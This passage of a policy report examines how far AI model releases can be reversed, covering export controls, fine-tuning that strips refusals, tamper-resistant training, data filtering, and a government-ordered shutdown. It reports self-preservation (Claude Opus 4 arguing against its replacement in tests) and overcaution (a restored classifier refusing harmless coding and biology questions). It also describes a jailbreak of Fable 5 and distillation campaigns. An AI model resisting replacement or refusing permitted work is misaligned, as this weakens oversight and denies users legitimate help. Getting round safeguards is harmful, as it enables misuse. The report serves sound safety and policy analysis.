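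The draft thus separates API access from the transfer of weights, roughly where Zhang drew the red line between reversible and irreversible access. However, it applies its lightest licensing requirement to the least reversible kind of transfer. Sending weights to one foreign customer would ordinarily require a full licence, while publishing them to everyone would get an automatic one. The ministry chose this because it wants to encourage open source, so controlling proliferation can't be its only aim.

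#### The first cases and the state of the draft

Within a week there were reports of the first approvals. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) relies on a 22 October post from an account linked to the state broadcaster. According to the post, the two companies had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". That is weaker than the approval claimed in the headline, because the licence requirement was not yet in force and registration is a different process. Still, if the post is accurate, the authorities already expect companies to go through some procedure before they open-source a covered model.

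The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the changes as proposed. The thresholds and exemptions could therefore change, while the registration duty continues to apply.

### The companies that an order can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints, which are companies or resources that many users depend on and that a government can regulate. Legal regimes differ considerably in which chokepoints they cover.

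| Regime | Next release | Hosts | Users | Existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Developer sets the terms | Developer can add conditions, as Z.AI did | Bound by use rules that are hard to enforce | Old terms continue; Llama's require deletion after a breach |
| EU AI Act | Commission can ask the provider to restrict it | Provider can end its contracts with them | Authorities can act against risky products | Provider can attempt a recall |
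| US export rules | No general control on publishing | No general duty for hosts of published weights | No licence needed for the published files themselves | Outside the rules |
| China's draft | Licence needed above the thresholds, automatic for open-sourcing | Licence needed to move restricted weights to foreign servers | Use through an API or app is exempt | Outside the rules if already public |

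Every regime has limited power over existing copies. Llama's licence requires a user in breach to delete the model, and the EU can request a recall, but both depend on a developer that no longer controls the files.

The US government has been considering ways to pressure companies instead. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration was considering adding Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, to the Entity List, which would subject its imports to licence restrictions. The administration was also reportedly considering an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

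Listing Moonshot might make its next model harder to build, but anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 could still run it as before. Host liability would affect models already in circulation, because an American cloud company would probably drop them within days of such an order. Host liability is therefore the more promising measure for reversing a release, especially for a model with trillions of parameters. However, it would cover only hosts that do business in the United States, and a customer could move to one elsewhere.

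Existing export controls can deter some users even without a new order. National Law Review warns that a business exposed to US export controls may risk violations through how it interacts with a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or Kimi. A defence supplier might delete a lawful download on that advice, but someone planning to misuse the same model has much less reason to follow it.

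## Fine-tuning after release and the safeguards that survive it

People who hold a copy of a published model can change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, costs a tiny fraction of the original training and produces new weights that they can also publish. After a release, other people can therefore add skills to the model, change how it behaves or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot correct the copies they hold.

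### What other people do with published weights

Many of these changes are useful. Tse and colleagues point to versions tuned for languages that large developers neglect and for specialised professional work. Security teams can adapt an open model to look for software flaws and respond to break-ins. Because they run it on their own machines, no provider can cut them off during an incident. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 also let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model.

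Outsiders can also repair a model without waiting for its developer. Tse and colleagues cite scholars who argue that people find and patch biases and security flaws sooner in open models, but add that this depends on whether the community has the skills and coordination to act on what it finds.

A fix to an open-weight model helps only the people who install it. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI restored an earlier version of the hosted model. It can't do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because a company that built a product on it would have to notice a corrected version, test it and switch. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few base models, an uncorrected flaw can make them fail together.

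Anyone who has a model's open weights can cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). Most users who want such a model don't need to make it themselves, because a skilled team can publish one for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

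Fine-tuning an open-weight model can also remove safeguards by accident, as it can on a provider's servers. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its help desk may make it less safe without knowing it.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it to behave in certain ways, such as refusing some requests. This later training changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of it in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over the underlying abilities. Someone who undoes the later training recovers those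 abilities without having to teach them to the model.

If the model never learned the material, it has no hidden ability to uncover. Someone who wants that ability has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more effort and usually more expertise than uncovering an existing one.

*Position* (2026) sorts controls on a model's capabilities by whether they act on the training data, the weights, or the system around the model. Input filters and limits on tools are part of the surrounding system, which someone who downloads the weights can leave out. Controls built into the weights come with the download, but the downloader can alter them. Choices about training data are the hardest to reverse, because the developer made them before the weights existed.

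Developers can also try to get the same result later through "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose a particular body of knowledge. If this really removed the knowledge, it would be far cheaper than training a new model from scratch. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it, because the model would fail a test of that knowledge in either case.

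### Training a model to resist later changes

In August 2024 a group of researchers claimed substantial progress on this problem. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model to undo it, and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attempt fails. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

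λ₁ · E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

The first term is small when the model still performs badly on the hazardous subject, on average, after simulated attacks, and the second is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λ values weight these terms.

The team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons. The questions cover neighbouring expert knowledge and avoid the dangerous details themselves. Guessing gets 25%. On the biosecurity questions:

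| Version of the model | Before the attacks | Average after 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. TAR did much better, but it reduced accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge by 10.6 points, averaged over the three subjects that the team tried to restrict. Few developers would accept that loss in a commercial model. TAR also helped much less when the researchers used it to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

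Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that their developers had claimed they could resist. Small changes in the test, and sometimes just chance variation between almost identical runs, made both defences much weaker. Some results contradicted the original claims. The paper also found that methods described as unlearning often leave the information easy to recover.

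TAR's inventors at first claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights. The current version of their paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thanks several members of Qi's team for discussions.

Qi and colleagues accepted that the defences may still make attacks harder, but wanted developers to make narrower claims about them. They compared the problem to the rating of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer knows that the certificate covers nothing else. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" should likewise specify which attacks the model withstood and under what limits.

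### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same architecture and each on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they left out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

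The filter worked in two stages. The researchers had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject, and a simple program searched the training collection for them. More than 90% of the documents in the collection contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then scored the rest and rejected those too close to the hazardous subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

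The team also tried a version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but the team preferred losing harmless documents to missing harmful ones.

Deep Ignorance tested its pretraining data filter with the biosecurity questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original set, so the paper dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. It also added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts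 the model's internal processing of hazardous material, lowered scores slightly more.

The advantage of filtering appeared once the team fine-tuned the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The result for harmless fine-tuning matters in practice because most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to remove its safeguards.

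#### What it cost

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability from filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects outside biology and closely related subjects, on common-sense reasoning and on reading comprehension. This compares very well with TAR's loss of ten points.

The filtering result may not carry over fully to a frontier model. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP biology questions right, and their models are weaker than other open models of the same size. They concede that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. A vaccine researcher might also want the knowledge the filter removes, and would have to add it back or use another model.

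#### Whether 10,000 steps is a lot

Fine-tuning attacks take little compute in absolute terms. The test attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps can probably run thousands. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say such an attack could cost tens of dollars.

Good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP Benchmark reports that its datasets and tests, which were designed to be fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000. Collecting dangerous material would probably take more expertise, and perhaps more money. But nobody has established how good the material has to be, so this obstacle is plausible but unmeasured. It should hinder an amateur far more than a state laboratory, which already employs people who know the subject.

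### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the filtered models with and without the abstracts. The models did poorly without the abstract but well when it was in the prompt, because the abstract contained the answer and their general reading ability was intact.

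This is a serious limit because many people now connect models to search tools that fetch documents. Circuit breaking helped by making the models worse at using such passages, and models with both defences held up best overall. However, none of the defences in the study survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

How much this matters depends on what the person could have done alone. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search would find the information, the model adds little, because a person could run the same search. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where someone has to know what to look for, which sources to trust and how to combine what they find. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same may hold for models. They knew of no direct test in large models that compared a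 model lacking the relevant knowledge but equipped with a search tool to one that had the knowledge.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, developers can't replace trained refusals with filtering.

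The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This slowed relearning slightly but often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the invented documents contained enough biology to help the models guess answers.

### The evidence in 2026

Later work supports filtering, with less uniform results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. It reports that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline and preserved useful abilities. Much of the harmful capability remained.

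Casper and colleagues (March 2026) cite a case in which data filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering can work well for an entire scientific field but does worse on narrow topics, and that its success depends on how the developer carries it out. Developers also rarely say how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare. Filtering may be especially difficult for computer security, because attacking a system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

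Defences added after training had improved little by the same date. Many papers claimed resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other teams tested the methods, the best held for only several hundred training steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented in 2026, argues that even resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of a safeguard.

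A new approach is to store what a model learns about dangerous subjects in parameters that the developer can remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a version called GRAM. Before training, GRAM adds a small block of parameters to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, training updates the virology blocks on every example but the general-purpose weights on only some. Deleting the blocks afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

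The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. With the relevant blocks deleted, the model performed almost as if it had never been trained on that material, and it resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data. By contrast, a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered after fine-tuning nearly to the level of one trained on all the data, which indicates that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

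With GRAM, a developer of open models could use one training run to publish the weights without the virology blocks and keep the complete model on its servers for vetted laboratories. Filtering would cost more because it would need a separate run for each version. GRAM also removed more than filtering did when half of the training data had no labels, which is closer to how real datasets look.

The results come from models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal improved with size in relative terms, as larger models fell further behind untreated models of the same size. But larger models still had more ability in the removed subject than smaller ones, and the risk of misuse depends on absolute ability. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says that nobody has tried GRAM at frontier scale and that the tests measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. It also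 warns that some hazardous skills may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

Other proposals would lock a model to approved hardware or encrypt its parameters so that it runs only after authorised decryption. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated these methods at frontier scale. A model that runs only with the developer's permission would also not be open-weight in the usual sense.

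### Which safeguards still count

The UK AI Security Institute compared the main techniques in August 2025. It presented its judgements as its researchers' best guesses, and nothing published since seems to have overturned them.

| Technique | The institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | One of the two most important techniques; web-scale filtering is costly and makes errors |
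| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Easy to undo at present; a major aim for research |
| Content filters supplied with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
| Marks that identify a model or its output | Removable with some effort, but useful for tracing |
| Audits with full access to the weights | The other of the two most important; they inform the decision to release |

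Some of the institute's staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the institute's high opinion of filtering isn't entirely independent. Tse and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026, but they rely partly on the same research. The better reason to accept the ranking is that it follows from the difference between hidden and missing knowledge, which Roland and colleagues also found using different models and a different method.

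Filtering is therefore the strongest safeguard a developer can build into weights it intends to publish, at least for scientific knowledge that it can separate from other knowledge. It delays misuse and makes it more expensive, but it doesn't protect against someone who has both good material and the skill to use it.

Trained refusals and supplied filters still protect against careless users and casual misuse, because many people run a model exactly as they downloaded it or use it through a company that has kept the safeguards in place. For them, a refusal works much as it does on a hosted model. But a developer shouldn't count on these safeguards when deciding whether a dangerous ability is safe to publish, because the people most likely to exploit that ability are also the most likely to remove the refusal.

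### Why measured ability at release is a lower bound

Before publishing a model, a developer usually tests what it can do. Suppose the model has weights θ and scores c(θ) on some hazardous task. People who download it can choose from a set M of changes that they have the money and skill to make. The ability that matters for misuse is the best they can achieve:

C = max c(m(θ)), over every change m in M.

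M includes the option of leaving the model unchanged, so C is at least c(θ). If the test is sound and doesn't reward guessing, the score at release is a lower bound on what a capable holder can get out of the model.

The gap between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning can be large. The RMU model in the table of TAR results scored 31.2% before any attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that stopped testing there could have concluded that the model lacked knowledge of the subject, yet its average score after fine-tuning was more than twice as high. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grew with model size, so the problem may be worst for frontier models.

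M also grows after the release, although θ stays the same. Hardware gets cheaper, researchers publish better training methods and datasets, and people connect the model to new tools. Casper and colleagues mention work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above its advertised results. Anyone who already has the weights can use such a method immediately.

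Developers can narrow the gap by attacking their own model before they publish it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. A failed attack shows only that one team, with its own methods and budget, did not succeed, so O'Brien and colleagues rightly describe their own attacks as a lower bound on the worst case. Tse and colleagues overstate the value of these simulations when they say that they give "tighter upper bounds" on what a model can do.

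Tse and colleagues nevertheless sensibly conclude that an open-weight model should be treated as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one. It is harder to say how large that margin should be, because it has to cover methods nobody has invented yet.

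## Switching off a hosted model

A developer that has kept a model's weights private can shut off all access to the model within a day. Anthropic did this with its two newest models in June 2026, after an order from the US government, and had both running again within three weeks.

### How a provider ends access

Every request to a hosted model includes the model's name. The provider can end access without users' cooperation by removing that name from the list its servers accept. Customers' software then gets an error instead of an answer. On Claude's API this is error 404, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The provider can then use the processors for something else.

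Switching off a hosted model is slightly harder when cloud companies also run it. Amazon's Bedrock and one of Google's services run Claude and set their own retirement dates, so a provider that wants to withdraw a model everywhere needs its partners to act too. This is still far easier than finding and removing mirrors of published weights, because the provider knows who its partners are and has contracts with them.

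Routine retirements take months only because providers give notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, so that customers have time to choose a replacement, test it and change their software. An emergency shutdown comes without this notice, so customers may lose the model before they have a replacement ready.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

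Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, but what happened next is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who has said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) mentions a Politico report that the company resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

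At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to immediately cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the worldwide shutdown was complete by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

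| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, by midnight | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The government approves access for selected US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public again | Selected US organisations, with talks on adding other partners |

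Switching off both models was the crudest way to comply, but probably the only way to do so immediately. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that determine users' nationality. A provider with such controls could have kept serving Americans.

#### The dispute over the danger

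A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Sacks said that this one enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The Commerce letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Still, the officials' worry is understandable, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed broadly, anyone with an account would have had something close to Mythos 5.

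Anthropic replied that the failure was narrow. As it understood the technique, someone had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It then tested other models on the same task, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also argued that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

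The test on other models is the best public evidence in the dispute. If it is accurate, the shutdown did not keep this ability from anyone. But Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, ran the test itself, and the test covers only what the Amazon researchers found. Evidence that this jailbreak was harmless would do little to reassure an official worried about the next one.

Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards in place before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view fairly, it weakens the department's case for the order.

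#### The terms of the return

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The less guarded model returned first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

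Anthropic made one change to the product and several promises to the government:

- It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, and users are told when this happens.
- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
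- Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will give staff and computing power to joint research.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale might have helped in June, because the two sides were arguing mainly about how much the Amazon finding added to existing tools. Based on Anthropic's evidence, it would score very low on that criterion.

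Anthropic admits that the new classifier in the restored service flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model also refused basic biology questions. A provider can correct such annoyances later, and Anthropic said it would try. Anthropic had kept the weights throughout, so it could restore the service by adding a filter and accepting requests again.

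### The legal criticism

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

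Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the authority for the order plausible on its face but the facts murky. His analysis depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the jailbreak.
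- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack could arguably count as controlled technology. Whether that justifies a ban on all foreign use depends on how well the safeguards work, which is the point the two sides disputed.
- **Remote use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, apparently because it thought the existing law insufficient.

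Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the text raised further doubts. The Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

The department might argue that access amounts to an export because a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The Review finds this hard to reconcile with the rules for ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form does not count as an export, even though an expert could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

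Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to settle the question.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper standards and a defined process for decisions like this one. Anthropic takes a similar position, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute. They seem right, even if Commerce was right about the jailbreak. A hosted model is so easy to switch off that the law is one of the few obstacles to doing it for a bad reason.

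### Whether users moved to open-weight models

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence on 13 June, the day after the shutdown. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, insist that none of this was coincidence. They argue that the order led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk, and that the most available alternatives are Chinese and open. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* likewise says that the shutdown helped Chinese developers.

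The dates show that competitors were quick to exploit the shutdown in their marketing, but not that it caused the releases. Z.AI cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in the time between the shutdown and the release, though it may have brought the announcement forward. The releases also aren't evidence that customers switched.

Graylin and Rosenwasser give usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that rise could have happened before June. It also has an obvious commercial explanation, since R Street puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price.

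A proper test would compare daily use of Claude and of open models in the weeks before and after 12 June, and count how many customers came back after 1 July. Neither article has these figures. Some businesses probably switched to an open model, or at least set one up as a backup, but nobody has shown that the number was large.

### Ordinary retirement

Providers switch off most hosted models because they have something newer to run. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to the older model and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time announcing the date in advance. OpenAI could reverse the 2025 removal because it still had the weights and the machines to run them.

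According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number served. The company therefore retires older models regularly. It announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November.

Retirement doesn't always end access. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, six months after giving notice, but kept it available to paying subscribers of its chat app and to API customers who ask for it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers were fond of the model, but does not promise to keep other models available.

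In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Safety was part of the motive. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when it had no ethical way to do so, it sometimes acted in ways that Anthropic calls concerning. The company also mentions the downsides for users and researchers and, most speculatively, the possible interests of the models themselves.

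Anthropic has promised to store the weights of its old models, so they could be restored, but a customer who needs one still depends on the company's willingness to run it.

If a provider withdrew a model because it was dangerous, keeping the weights also creates a risk that someone will steal them years later. Deleting every copy would remove that risk but make the withdrawal permanent. Anthropic's published commitment to keep model weights has no exception for a model withdrawn as too dangerous.

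### What a shutdown leaves in place

After a hosted model is switched off, users keep the answers it gave them. If someone had used Fable 5 on 10 June to find a flaw in a bank's software, they would still have known about the flaw on 13 June. Only the bank could have dealt with that, by fixing the flaw.

#### Models trained on the answers

Models that competitors have already distilled from a hosted model also keep working after the developer shuts it down. The largest distillation case Anthropic has reported concerns Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen. This account comes from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as described in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

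Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the responses. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 43,000 per account. The peak was almost 3 million exchanges a day.

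These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and are not easy to reconcile with its earlier ones. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, alleged 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, but the later count is much larger and involves far fewer accounts. The two may describe different operations, or Anthropic may have changed how it counts.

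Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June allegation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories, including SenseTime. On 8 September, the FBI and other American agencies issued an alert naming six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, for systematically extracting the abilities of American models. The alert adds some weight to Anthropic's account, though the agencies are hardly neutral.

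If the account is broadly right, the June shutdown did nothing to stop the campaign, because Alibaba was extracting answers from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which the order had left running. If Anthropic had switched those models off in August, Alibaba would still have kept its training data and finished models.

It is much less clear how much Qwen benefited. The number of exchanges measures only effort, and Alibaba also had other training data. But if a laboratory publishes the weights of a distilled model, some of the hosted model's abilities end up in files that nobody can recall. Anthropic made this point in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and added that such copies are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

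Prepared competitors can also collect answers quickly. According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. At Alibaba's peak rate, a competitor could have collected about 9 million exchanges in the three days that Fable 5 was available in June. Banning accounts helps, but access resellers replace them, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

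Safeguards on a running model are probably more useful against distillation than shutting the model down later. Anthropic says that Z.AI first tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, found its defences harder to get past, and turned to Opus 4.6. Fable's defences protected the newer model, but the older one was still available to copy.

#### Stolen weights and disrupted customers

Switching off the servers has no effect on stolen weights, which the provider can no more recall than weights it had published itself.

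A shutdown also causes harm. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 had a few hours on 12 June, instead of 60 days, to move to another model. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a hurried replacement can break things that worked before. Getting access back on 1 July let the business resume its work but did not make up for missed deadlines or lost customers.

The losses in June were probably smaller than they might have been, because Fable 5 was three days old and few companies can have depended on it yet. An equally sudden order against a model in use for a year would disrupt far more companies.

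## Default access rules for hosted models

A provider can make a hosted model safer without shutting it down. It can change the default access rules, for example by blocking some users or refusing certain requests, and reverse the change later. But a new rule applies only to future requests, and it can be expensive for customers who built products around the old one.

### The settings and what changing them repairs

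Default access is made up of several settings, which a provider can change separately.

| Setting | What a later change repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign up | Blocked accounts can send no more requests | Answers those users already have |
| Refused capabilities | The model stops giving a kind of help, or starts giving it | Help it has already given, or time lost by people it wrongly refused |
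| Tools | The model can take no more actions in outside systems | Files it deleted and messages it sent |
| Fine-tuning | Nobody can use the customised version any longer | That version's answers, and the examples the customer trained it on |
| Logs | The provider starts or stops keeping a record | Gaps in the old record, and any leaked copies |
| Identity checks | Future users must show who they are | Past users who never did |

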